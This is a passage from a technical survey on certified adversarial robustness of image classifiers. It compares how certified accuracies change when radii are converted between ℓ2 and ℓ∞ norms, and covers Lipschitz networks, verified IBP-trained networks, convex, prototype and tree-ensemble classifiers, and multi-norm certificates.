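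## What do published certified accuracies become after conversion?

Published tables usually give certified accuracy at two or three radii in the network's native norm. Converting a radius from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, and converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 leaves it unchanged. Comparing the converted results with those in other papers takes more care, because the radii rarely match.

### The figures in the other norm

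LipNeXt has the best ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues trained a version with 512 million parameters using extra images generated by a diffusion model. It classifies 92.7% of the unperturbed test images correctly and certifies 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% of them at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Without the extra images, a version with 64 million parameters certifies 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% at the same radii, and one with 256 million certifies 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3%.

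Two other ℓ2-Lipschitz networks are useful for comparison. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which uses matrices that preserve Euclidean length by reversing every direction in a learned subspace and leaving the perpendicular directions unchanged. AOL, an earlier design by Prach and Lampert, rescales its layers so that they become almost orthogonal. It has lower accuracy than the other two at small radii but retains more accuracy at large ones.

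The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 figures for LipNeXt without generated data come from the 64-million-parameter version. SortNet is the ℓ∞-native sorting network from the first section.

| Dataset | Published radius | Arithmetic | Radius in the other norm | With generated data | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 36 ÷ 55.4 = 0.65 | ℓ∞, 0.65/255 | LipNeXt 81.7, BRONet 78.3 | LipNeXt 71.2, BRONet 70.6, AOL 64.0 |
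| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 72 ÷ 55.4 = 1.30 | ℓ∞, 1.30/255 | LipNeXt 68.6, BRONet 67.4 | LipNeXt 59.2, BRONet 57.2, AOL 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 108 ÷ 55.4 = 1.95 | ℓ∞, 1.95/255 | LipNeXt 55.8, BRONet 54.5 | AOL 49.0, LipNeXt 45.9, BRONet 42.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ2, 108/255 | 108 ÷ 110.9 = 0.97 | ℓ∞, 0.97/255 | – | LipNeXt 18.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 255 ÷ 388 = 0.66 | ℓ∞, 0.66/255 | – | LipNeXt 22.4 |
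| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | unchanged | ℓ2, 0.008 | – | SortNet 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | unchanged | ℓ2, 0.031 | – | SortNet 40.39 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | unchanged | ℓ2, 0.3 | – | SortNet 93.40 |

In an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest possible change to a pixel value is one grey level, so the ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255 in the first row allows no change at all. The 81.7% certified accuracy then covers only the unperturbed image. The converted certificate covers actual changes only if the attacker can alter values by fractions of a grey level, for instance after the image has been resized. Covering a change of one full grey level in every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 55.4/255, at which LipNeXt's certified accuracy with generated data is between 68.6% and 81.7%.

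The ImageNet row assumes the usual input size of 224 × 224. The network in that row has two billion parameters and classifies 41.0% of the unperturbed images correctly. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and it certifies 41.2% of images at that radius, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of less than a tenth of a grey level.

### Budgets that fall between the listed radii

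The two standard ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. Covering them with an ℓ2 certificate requires radii of 0.435 (about 110.9/255) and 1.74 (about 443/255). Neither radius appears in the tables.

Certified accuracy never increases with the radius, so a published figure is an upper limit for every larger radius and a lower limit for every smaller one. LipNeXt's 55.8% at 108/255 is an upper limit on the accuracy it can certify by conversion at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The tables give no lower limit for that budget because their largest radius is slightly smaller than the conversion requires.

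An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 converts to an ℓ2 radius of 110.9/255, which is close enough to 108/255 to estimate the certified accuracy. Between 72/255 and 108/255, LipNeXt loses 12.8 percentage points, or about 0.36 for each additional 1/255. Continuing at that rate to 110.9/255 would lower its certified accuracy by one more point, to about 55%. The same calculation gives about 48% for AOL and 45% for the smaller LipNeXt without generated data.

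No such estimate is possible for 8/255, because the required radius is four times the largest in the tables. The 55.8% is still an upper limit there, but it is too loose to be useful.

### Native ℓ∞ results at the same budgets

The highest ℓ∞ certified accuracies at 2/255 come from ordinary ReLU networks, whose architecture provides no useful guarantee. Their certificates come from a verifier, a separate program that examines the weights for each image. Certified training makes this verification feasible. Most current training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper bounds for every neuron through the network and penalises the network if the resulting score ranges allow a wrong prediction.

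Two papers add a teacher network. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), first trains a teacher on adversarial examples, then trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping the interval bounds tight. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), instead trains the second network to match the teacher's class probabilities.

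The table compares their certified accuracies, in per cent, with those of by-construction networks. The entries for converted certificates are upper limits, taken from the accuracy at the nearest smaller radius.

| Network | Source of the certificate | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | verifier | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |
| CC-Dist | verifier | 64.60 | 35.52 | 27.88 |
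| SortNet | ℓ∞-native architecture | 56.94 | 40.39 | 18.18 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | conversion from ℓ2 | at most 55.8 | no useful limit | – |
| AOL | conversion from ℓ2 | at most 49.0 | no useful limit | – |
| LipNeXt, no generated data | conversion from ℓ2 | at most 45.9 | no useful limit | at most 18.0 |

At 2/255, SortNet leads the converted LipNeXt certificate by only one or two points when LipNeXt is trained with generated data. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two are nearly level even without that data. LipNeXt is also far more accurate on unperturbed images, with 92.7% against 67.72% on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% against 25.69% on Tiny-ImageNet. At these small budgets, an architecture built for ℓ2 can lose a factor of √d in radius when its certificate is converted to ℓ∞ and still nearly match one built for ℓ∞. Part of the reason is that ℓ2-Lipschitz networks have had more development, larger models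 and more data.

Both kinds trail the verified networks by more than seven points. The verified figures take much longer to compute. De Palma allows the verifier up to ten minutes per image and estimates about 30 hours for the whole CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255. SortNet and LipNeXt need one forward pass per image on CIFAR-10.

A verifier alone is not enough either. The teacher that Melis and colleagues trained for 2/255 keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images they tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

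A figure higher than 65.08% may be possible for this type of network. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several older methods with an automated search. At 2/255, retuning SABR, which propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, raised its clean and certified accuracy by more than one percentage point each.

### Do Lipschitz-based methods lead at 8/255?

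De Palma refers to the "superiority of Lipschitz-based techniques" at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The paper's comparison supports this with a single architecture, SortNet, which certifies 40.39%, about five points more than CC-Dist, and classifies almost the same share of unperturbed images correctly (54.84% against 55.13%). Melis and colleagues report the same certified accuracy for SortNet and also place it ahead of their own method.

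SortNet's lead is specific to the 8/255 budget. It trails CC-Dist by almost eight points at 2/255 and by almost ten on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64, at a budget of 1/255, it certifies 9.54% against 13.96%. The claim therefore holds for an ℓ∞-native sorting network at 8/255, but not for Lipschitz networks in general.

ℓ∞-distance networks had reached nearly the same level before SortNet. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* raised their certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% by changing the training procedure. Generated data has since helped SortNet too: De Palma cites work from 2024 by Altstidl and co-workers, who improved on the previous best result at 8/255 by 1.39 points, to about 41.8%. This seems to be the highest deterministic figure at that budget.

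The certified accuracy of ordinary networks has barely improved at this radius. In the results that Melis and colleagues collect, plain IBP training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28%, within 0.6 points of AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues also find that progress has stalled here, and their retuning often failed to raise certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this regime. That would fit the results, but nobody has proved it for networks that a full verifier checks. The limits in the previous section concern certificates from layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds.

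### What an attack on an ℓ2 network reveals

Lai and colleagues also tested BRONet directly in ℓ∞, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The network, trained without generated data, kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. No ℓ∞ certificate for that network can give a higher certified accuracy at these radii.

At 2/255, the ℓ2 network BRONet withstands the attack about as well as networks trained for ℓ∞. AD-CERT keeps 68.39% accuracy and CC-Dist 70.71% against the same collection of attacks. However, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 65.08%, while BRONet's is at most 42.5% after conversion. For at least 26% of the test images, neither the attack nor the converted certificate determines whether BRONet is robust.

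Most of that gap probably does not come from the change of norm. Lai and colleagues also attacked a smaller BRONet in ℓ2, at a radius of 108/255, which is almost exactly the ℓ2 radius that an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires. The network kept 62.6% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy was only 40.4%, a gap of 22 points without any conversion. The two networks differ in size and an attack can miss perturbations, so this comparison only roughly separates the effect of the norm change from that of loose ℓ2 certificates. Still, it suggests that a tighter ℓ2 certificate would help more than a better conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

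At 8/255, however, even a perfect ℓ∞ analysis of BRONet could certify no more than 21.0% of the images, about half of SortNet's 40.39%. Most of the shortfall is therefore a real weakness of the network. Lai and colleagues describe their ℓ∞ results as competitive, which is fair for 2/255 but not for 8/255, where the certified methods they list have about 35% accuracy under attack.

This does not show that every ℓ2-Lipschitz network must be weak at 8/255, because BRONet was trained for ℓ2 radii of up to 108/255, about a quarter of what 8/255 requires. A network trained for much larger ℓ2 margins would presumably lose clean accuracy but do better at the larger budget. AOL already shows a milder version of this tradeoff. It classifies only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly but has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated data.

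### Smoothing once led at 2/255 by conversion

In 2019, Salman and co-authors obtained the leading ℓ∞ results at 2/255 using only ℓ2 methods. They used adversarial training to improve randomized smoothing, then certified the resulting classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their certified accuracy was about 68% with pre-training and additional unlabelled images, and about 61% without.

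Verified networks have overtaken the second figure. AD-CERT reaches 65.08% with a deterministic guarantee, using only the CIFAR-10 training set. The 68% is still higher than any figure in the table above, but it depends on extra data and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Hu and colleagues also note that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes to certify one image, so most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, a figure near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

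Smoothing and LipNeXt can be compared without a change of norm, since both certificates start in ℓ2 and lose the same factor in conversion. LipNeXt's estimated 55% at 2/255 is below both 2019 figures, but its certificate is deterministic and requires only a single forward pass.

### How data, size and tuning affect the comparison

Generated data changes the ranking more than most architectural choices do. At 108/255, it raises the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters from 43.3% to 54.9% and that of BRONet from 42.5% to 54.5%. These gains of about 12 points are as large as the gap between SortNet and the LipNeXt without generated data at 2/255. None of the native ℓ∞ results in the second table use generated data, so comparing them with the LipNeXt row that does favors the converted certificate.

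Increasing model size does not always raise certified accuracy. Without generated data, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raises LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowers its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated data, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raises certified accuracy at the same radius by 0.9 points. The verified networks are much smaller, with seven layers, and a network near LipNeXt's size would be difficult to verify.

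Small differences among the verified networks deserve little weight. De Palma repeated the CIFAR-10 training six times and found mean certified accuracies of 64.43% at 2/255 and 35.05% at 8/255, slightly below the figures in the table, which come from the first run. Many papers on certified training also tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, the results were worse in every case. The verified figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, but probably not by enough to explain differences of eight or ten points.

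### ℓ∞ certificates read as ℓ2 certificates

In the opposite direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, SortNet's radius of 8/255 becomes 0.031, compared with the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.141. Reaching 0.141 by conversion would require an ℓ∞ radius of 36/255, 4.5 times the larger of the two standard budgets. SortNet could certify at most 40.39% of the images at that radius, and the published tables don't rule out 0%. LipNeXt certifies 71.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 without generated data.

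The comparison may greatly understate SortNet's true ℓ2 robustness because it uses a converted certificate. As shown in the third section, the ℓ2 radius of an ℓ∞-distance network can be anywhere from its ℓ∞ radius to √d times that radius. No direct ℓ2 evaluation of SortNet or of ℓ∞-distance networks seems to have been published. An ordinary ℓ2 attack would narrow the range. For example, if perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.05 caused many images to be misclassified, the converted radius would be close to the true radius for those images.

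### Why conversion cannot work on MNIST at 0.3

The usual ℓ∞ budgets on MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3, and native methods do very well at both. At 0.3, AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of the test images, plain IBP training 93.80% and SortNet 93.40%. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 to cover the same budget.

No classifier can have such certificates for most of the test set, because handwritten digits are too close together in ℓ2. If a classifier correctly certifies two digits from different classes at a radius of 8.4, the images must be at least 16.8 apart, because the point halfway between them can have only one label. Their squared distance is then at least 282.

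The squared distance between two images x and y is

‖x − y‖2² = ‖x‖2² + ‖y‖2² − 2 x · y.

Pixel values are never negative, so the last term can only reduce the total. The squared lengths of the two images must therefore sum to at least 282, so at least one squared length is 141 or more.

Few MNIST digits contain enough ink to be 16.8 apart. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.1307 and a standard deviation of about 0.3081, so the average squared pixel value is 0.1307² + 0.3081² ≈ 0.112. An image has 784 pixels, so its average squared length is about 88. Two images with this squared length are at most √176 ≈ 13.3 apart.

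This puts a ceiling on certified accuracy for any classifier. Images with a squared length below 141 can be certified in only one class, since two of them from different classes would be too close together. At most 88/141, or about 62%, of the images can have a squared length of 141 or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 88. The largest class, the ones, makes up about 11% of the test set, so certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 8.4 cannot exceed about 75%, allowing for a slightly higher average in the test set. The true ceiling must be far lower, since the calculation allows for an unrealistic dataset in which 62% of the images have a squared length of exactly 141 and the rest are blank.

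Native ℓ∞ certificates exceed this ceiling by almost 20 points, so converted certificates from ℓ2-Lipschitz networks could not match them, however much those networks improved. At a budget of 0.1, the required ℓ2 radius is only 2.8 and the two squared lengths need to sum to just 31, so the argument rules out almost nothing. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% at this budget, and whether an ℓ2 network could match that depends on how well it can be trained.

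## Can the norm be chosen after the network is trained?

In ℓ2-Lipschitz and ℓ∞-distance networks, the architecture fixes the native norm. With three other kinds of classifier, we can choose the norm after training and compute a certified radius in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ without converting it from another norm.

### One gradient for every norm

For any norm used to measure the perturbation, the dual norm of a score's gradient g gives the score's steepest slope at one input. For most networks this proves nothing about nearby inputs, because the slope can change a short distance away. Convex functions are an exception. Their graphs curve upwards or run straight, so the tangent plane at any point lies on or below the whole graph.

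Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues build a certificate on this fact in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. Their classifier has two classes and one convex score h, and it predicts class 1 when h(x) is positive. The tangent bound and Hölder's inequality give

h(x + δ) ≥ h(x) + g · δ ≥ h(x) − ‖g‖q · ‖δ‖p,

where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

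‖δ‖p < h(x) / ‖g‖q.

The bound holds for perturbations of any size, because the tangent plane never rises above the graph of h. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass and requires no Lipschitz constant for h. Where h has a kink, the slope of any plane that touches the graph there from below can be used instead.

For example, let h(x) = x1² + x2² − 1, so that class 1 is everything outside a circle of radius 1. At (2, 2), the score is 7 and the gradient is (4, 4):

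| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of g | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.59 |
| ℓ2 | 5.66 | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| ℓ∞ | 8 | 0.875 | 1.29 |

The certified ℓ2 radius is √n times the certified ℓ∞ radius, where n is the effective number of coordinates. The reduction from the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ radius therefore depends on the gradient at each image instead of always being a factor of √d.

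The architecture ensures convexity through two constraints that do not depend on a norm. After the first layer, all weights between hidden layers must be nonnegative, and the activation must be convex and nondecreasing, as ReLU is.

However, only class 1 gets certificates. For an input in class 2, the quantity that must not change sign is −h, whose tangent plane lies above its graph. At (0.1, 0) in the example, −h is 0.99 and the gradient has length 0.2, so the formula would give an ℓ2 radius of 4.95, although the circle is only 0.9 away.

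One-sided protection suits applications such as spam filtering, where an attacker wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to attempt the reverse. With several classes and a convex score for each, the method fails, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest making one score convex and the others concave, which still protects a single class.

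### What the feature map costs

A convex score restricts the shape of class 2, which must be a convex region. If one class forms a cluster and the other a ring around it, the classifier can certify the ring but cannot even separate the classes with the roles reversed. To avoid this, the CIFAR-10 version first maps the input to

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|),

where μ is the mean of each colour channel, and applies the convex score to the result. The radius then has to be divided by the Lipschitz constant of φ. Every input coordinate now appears twice, so a change of ε can become two changes of ε. The constant is therefore at most 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

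This doesn't always favor ℓ∞, because the gradient also has twice as many entries and the ℓ∞ certificate divides by the sum of their absolute values. If both copies of a coordinate have the same slope, the certificate loses a factor of 2 in every norm. If only one copy has a nonzero slope, the certificate loses nothing in ℓ∞, a factor of √2 in ℓ2, and a factor of 2 in ℓ1.

Without the map, a convex classifier reached only 73.4% training accuracy and 57.3% test accuracy at distinguishing cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. It could in principle fit the training set perfectly, because no cat image is a weighted average of the dog images, so the shortfall in training accuracy is a problem of training.

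### The same model in three norms

The results differ by norm, as expected from the dual norms. In ℓ1, the convex classifiers matched or beat every baseline on four two-class tasks. The largest gain was on Malimg, a dataset of malware files shown as 512 × 512 images with one byte per pixel. The ℓ1 radii on this dataset were about 100 times those of randomized smoothing. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ1 radius of r covers any change to r bytes.

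The convex classifier's ℓ2 radii were generally a little smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. Its ℓ∞ radii were comparable to those from smoothing and from a verifier, but ℓ∞-distance networks did much better on MNIST threes against eights and on Fashion-MNIST shirts against T-shirts. On cats against dogs, the ℓ∞-distance network's accuracy stayed close to 50%, so that task offered no useful comparison with a network designed for ℓ∞.

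Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how gradients change with image size. In a larger image, the score depends less on any single pixel, which shrinks ‖g‖∞ and enlarges the ℓ1 radius. The ℓ∞ certificate divides by ‖g‖1, which sums all the small slopes. Computing a certificate takes about 2 milliseconds on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with almost 6 seconds for smoothing.

### Prototypes and two separate norms

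A nearest-prototype classifier stores labelled points called prototypes and gives each input the label of the closest one. Training fixes the norm that measures distance to the prototypes, but the norm that measures the perturbation can still be chosen afterwards.

If a nearest prototype classifier measures distance in the same norm that bounds the perturbation, the triangle inequality directly certifies a radius of half the difference between the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class and the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) works out what certification is possible for all nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

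Euclidean distance is the convenient case. Let v be a prototype of the right class and w one of a wrong class. A perturbation makes w at least as close as v when

‖x + δ − v‖2² ≥ ‖x + δ − w‖2².

Both sides contain ‖δ‖2², which cancels, and the rest is linear in δ:

2δ · (w − v) ≥ ‖x − w‖2² − ‖x − v‖2².

The boundary between two prototypes is therefore a flat hyperplane, and its exact distance in ℓp is

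(‖x − w‖2² − ‖x − v‖2²) / (2‖w − v‖q).

This is the formula for a linear classifier whose gradient is proportional to w − v. The loss in converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ depends on how many pixels differ between the two prototypes.

With many prototypes, an attacker has to bring the input closer to some wrong prototype than to every right one. For Euclidean distance, each wrong prototype gives a list of linear conditions, and standard convex optimisation finds the nearest point that meets them. On MNIST with 4,000 prototypes, this takes between half a second and 1.3 seconds per image. The full grid for computing the exact radius is:

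| Distance to prototypes | ℓ1 perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| ℓ2 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the ℓ1 row, the difficulty of the problem depends on whether the coordinates share a budget. An ℓ1 distance is a sum over coordinates, and an ℓ∞ budget lets each coordinate move independently, so the problem splits into d easy ones. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the attacker has to choose which coordinates to change, which is a hard combinatorial problem.

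The ℓ∞ row is hard for a different reason. Just deciding whether any valid image is closer to a given wrong prototype than to all the right ones can be as hard as solving an arbitrary logic puzzle, whatever the perturbation norm.

Matching the two norms therefore does not make the exact radius easy to compute, but valid lower bounds on it are still available. These bounds come from comparing only one prototype of the correct class with each prototype of the wrong classes, which is fast for ℓ∞ distance in all three perturbation norms. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, such bounds certified 78.68% of the images, and 78.86% were still classified correctly under attack.

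### What the mismatch costs on MNIST

The Euclidean prototype classifier of Voráček and Hein has exact radii in every norm, so it can be used to separate the real loss from the conversion loss. Its robust accuracy is 85.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Certifying that radius by conversion would require an ℓ2 radius of 2.8, and accuracy is already down to 56.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 2. Calculating the ℓ∞ radius directly therefore recovers at least 29.7 percentage points.

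Similarly, the average certified radii are 1.96 in ℓ2 and 0.16 in ℓ∞, a ratio of about 12, while √d is 28. This ratio corresponds to roughly 150 effective pixels out of 784, which is plausible for digits on a black background.

Some of the loss is real and comes from using the wrong distance. Two classifiers with ℓ∞-distance prototypes reached certified accuracies of 91.2% and 93.5% at the same ℓ∞ radius, between five and eight points higher than the Euclidean one, although both were less accurate than it on unperturbed images.

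A loose certificate can reduce the share of images certified by more than that, even without a change of norm. For an earlier Euclidean prototype classifier, the triangle inequality certified 34.4% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, while the exact calculation certified 67.1%.

Being able to choose the norm after training is much less useful on CIFAR-10, because pixel distances poorly reflect what photographs show. The Euclidean classifier has 49.2% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is 32.7%, far below SortNet's 56.94%.

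### Prototypes in a learned space

A common remedy is to place the prototypes in a neural network's feature space. Voráček and Hein did this with LPIPS, a distance between network features that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and the classifier certified 40.5% of the images against perturbations measured in LPIPS.

Those certificates did not carry over to pixel norms, because the certified ball is in feature space and a small change in pixels can change the features a lot. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy fell to 23% at radius 2/255 and to 0% at 8/255.

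*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) states the condition that would close this gap. If the feature network stretches distances by at most a factor of L, a radius of ε in feature space guarantees a radius of ε/L at the input. The theorem allows any distance in either space, and the paper uses ℓ2 in both.

Adding Gaussian noise to training images and penalising features that move too far encourages a small L. On MNIST, the resulting prototype classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, at a budget of 0.20, while networks without the penalty lost almost all their accuracy. Random samples cannot prove a bound on L, so the result is not a certificate. Orthogonal layers would guarantee a bound, but they would also make ℓ2 the native norm again.

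### Stumps, trees and boxes

Decision trees compare single features with thresholds. The simplest tree, a stump, makes one comparison and returns one of two values. A deeper tree makes a chain of comparisons, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes.

For a single decision tree, any ℓp norm can be chosen after training. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, show that the point of a box closest to a given input is the same in every ℓp norm. To find it, each coordinate outside the box's range is moved to the nearest end of that range. The exact radius is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different prediction.

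A decision tree's depth limits how much is lost in converting a certified radius from one norm to another. A tree of depth 5 checks at most five features on the way to a leaf, so its exact ℓ2 radius is at most √5 ≈ 2.2 times its ℓ∞ radius, even if the input has thousands of features.

In practice, people use ensembles, which add up the outputs of many stumps or trees. For stumps, the total is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose the worst value for each feature separately, so adding up the results gives the ensemble's exact worst-case output. Andriushchenko and Hein introduced this calculation in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

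When p is finite, the features share one budget. Suppose the thresholds of three features are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 away, and crossing them lowers the score by 3, 4 and 6. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can cross all three, for a loss of 13. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the squared distances of the crossed thresholds can sum to at most 0.25. Those squares are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, so the attacker can cross either the first two, for a loss of 7, or the third alone, for a loss of 6.

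With many features, this is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack when each has a weight and a value. Wang and colleagues use it to prove that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every finite p above 0. Verification is easy again for ℓ0, which counts changed features, because every change then adds the same amount to the norm.

The hardness is less of a problem than it sounds, because rounding the budget to a fine grid gives a safe approximation that runs quickly. On MNIST twos against sixes, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.3, the approximation gave a verified error (the share of test inputs without a correct certified prediction) of 9.69%, compared with the exact value of 9.64%, and ran 82 times faster.

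For ensembles of deeper trees, exact verification is NP-complete in every norm, but ℓ∞ still has a geometric advantage because its ball is a box. If every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes share a point, so checking pairs is enough. This fails when one of the sets is a Euclidean ball. For example, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can raise either of two features by 0.4 but not both, because that requires a perturbation of about 0.57.

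Restricting the ensemble can make verification easier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the attacker's budget apart. An attacker's change to one feature can then affect at most one tree, and verification takes close to linear time. The gap between two thresholds on one feature is the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so this design ties the ensemble to a budget more than to a norm.

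The fast method relies on every tree's vote counting equally. Boosted ensembles add scores of different sizes, as *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out, so spacing the thresholds does not remove the knapsack problem for finite p. Wang and colleagues' hard examples already use each feature in only one stump.

*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) changes the distance instead. It builds a linear model from the paths that inputs take through a forest and certifies that model's robustness using a distance between those paths. The certificates don't apply to the original forest or to perturbations measured on the raw input.

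### Training still favours one norm

A radius can be computable in every norm and still be small in some of them. Wang and colleagues show this most clearly, because they compared training methods on the same kind of model, stump ensembles. The table gives verified error in per cent for ensembles trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, with figures in parentheses for ensembles trained for the norm in that column.

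| Task | Budgets in ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | ℓ∞ error | ℓ1 error | ℓ2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3, 1.0, 0.7 | 10.94 | 99.27 (35.77) | 99.27 (39.42) |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 19.30 | 57.05 (32.20) | 81.05 (49.55) |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.8 | 3.60 | 17.46 (16.23) | 66.45 (36.56) |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.8 | 8.69 | 44.22 (33.46) | 85.52 (76.98) |

The breast cancer ensemble is robust in ℓ∞ and almost completely unprotected in the other two norms. During training, no feature could change by more than 0.3, so the ensemble could safely rely on a few features with distant thresholds. An ℓ1 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one of those features by the full 1.0. In a separate test of an ensemble trained for ℓ∞ on this task, arbitrary changes to a single feature gave an error of 95.62%.

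The budgets matter because Wang and colleagues chose them so that no ball contained another. When the budget is instead 0.3 in both norms, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and training for ℓ∞ gives 3.30% error in ℓ1 on ones and fives, close to the 2.81% from training for ℓ1.

Training for ℓ1 raised the ℓ∞ error on all four tasks in the table, for example from 3.60% to 11.59% on ones and fives. It also made the ensemble less accurate on unperturbed inputs in three of the four tasks.

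The other two constructions also favour a norm, but less obviously. Voráček and Hein trained their Euclidean prototypes to enlarge the ℓ2 radius. The convex networks have no native norm, but their training penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient, which directly rewards ℓ2 robustness. Penalising ‖g‖1 instead would target ℓ∞ robustness. That penalty hardly made gradients sparser in the ordinary networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and whether it would do so in convex networks is an open question.

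## Can one network be certified in several norms at once?

An attacker may change a few pixel values a lot or change all of them slightly. Protecting an image against both attacks requires an ℓ1 radius and an ℓ∞ radius for the same network, because at commonly used radii neither ball contains the other. Researchers measure success by union certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies in every chosen norm, each at its own radius. This share cannot exceed the lowest single-norm certified accuracy.

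### What two certificates imply about a third

Let g again be the gradient of the winning score minus a rival's score. Suppose the architecture guarantees that ‖g‖1 is at most A and ‖g‖∞ is at most B at every input. For a margin m, the dual norms then give r∞ = m/A and r1 = m/B. The two bounds also limit the ℓ2 slope. Each squared entry of g is at most its own absolute value times the largest absolute value in g, so

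‖g‖2² ≤ ‖g‖1 · ‖g‖∞ ≤ AB.

Dividing the margin by √(AB) gives

r2 ≥ √(r1 · r∞).

An ℓ2 attacker needs either a few very steep coordinates or many moderately steep ones. The bound on ‖g‖∞ excludes the very steep coordinates, and the bound on ‖g‖1 limits the number of moderately steep ones.

For example, if r1 = 1 and r∞ = 8/255, the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.177, which is above the customary CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141. The norm inequalities alone give 0.031 from the ℓ∞ certificate and 0.018 from the ℓ1 certificate. The new bound does not depend on the number of coordinates.

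ℓ∞-distance networks gain nothing from this. The gradient of each score has a single nonzero entry of size 1, so for the difference of two scores both ‖g‖1 and ‖g‖∞ can be as large as 2. Both radii are therefore m/2, and so is their geometric mean, which is the ℓ2 radius that conversion already gave. ℓ2-Lipschitz networks do not gain either. Their ℓ2 radius converts to r1 = r2 and r∞ = r2/√d, and the geometric mean of those two is about r2/7.4 on CIFAR-10. The bound helps only if the design or the training controls ‖g‖1 and ‖g‖∞ separately.

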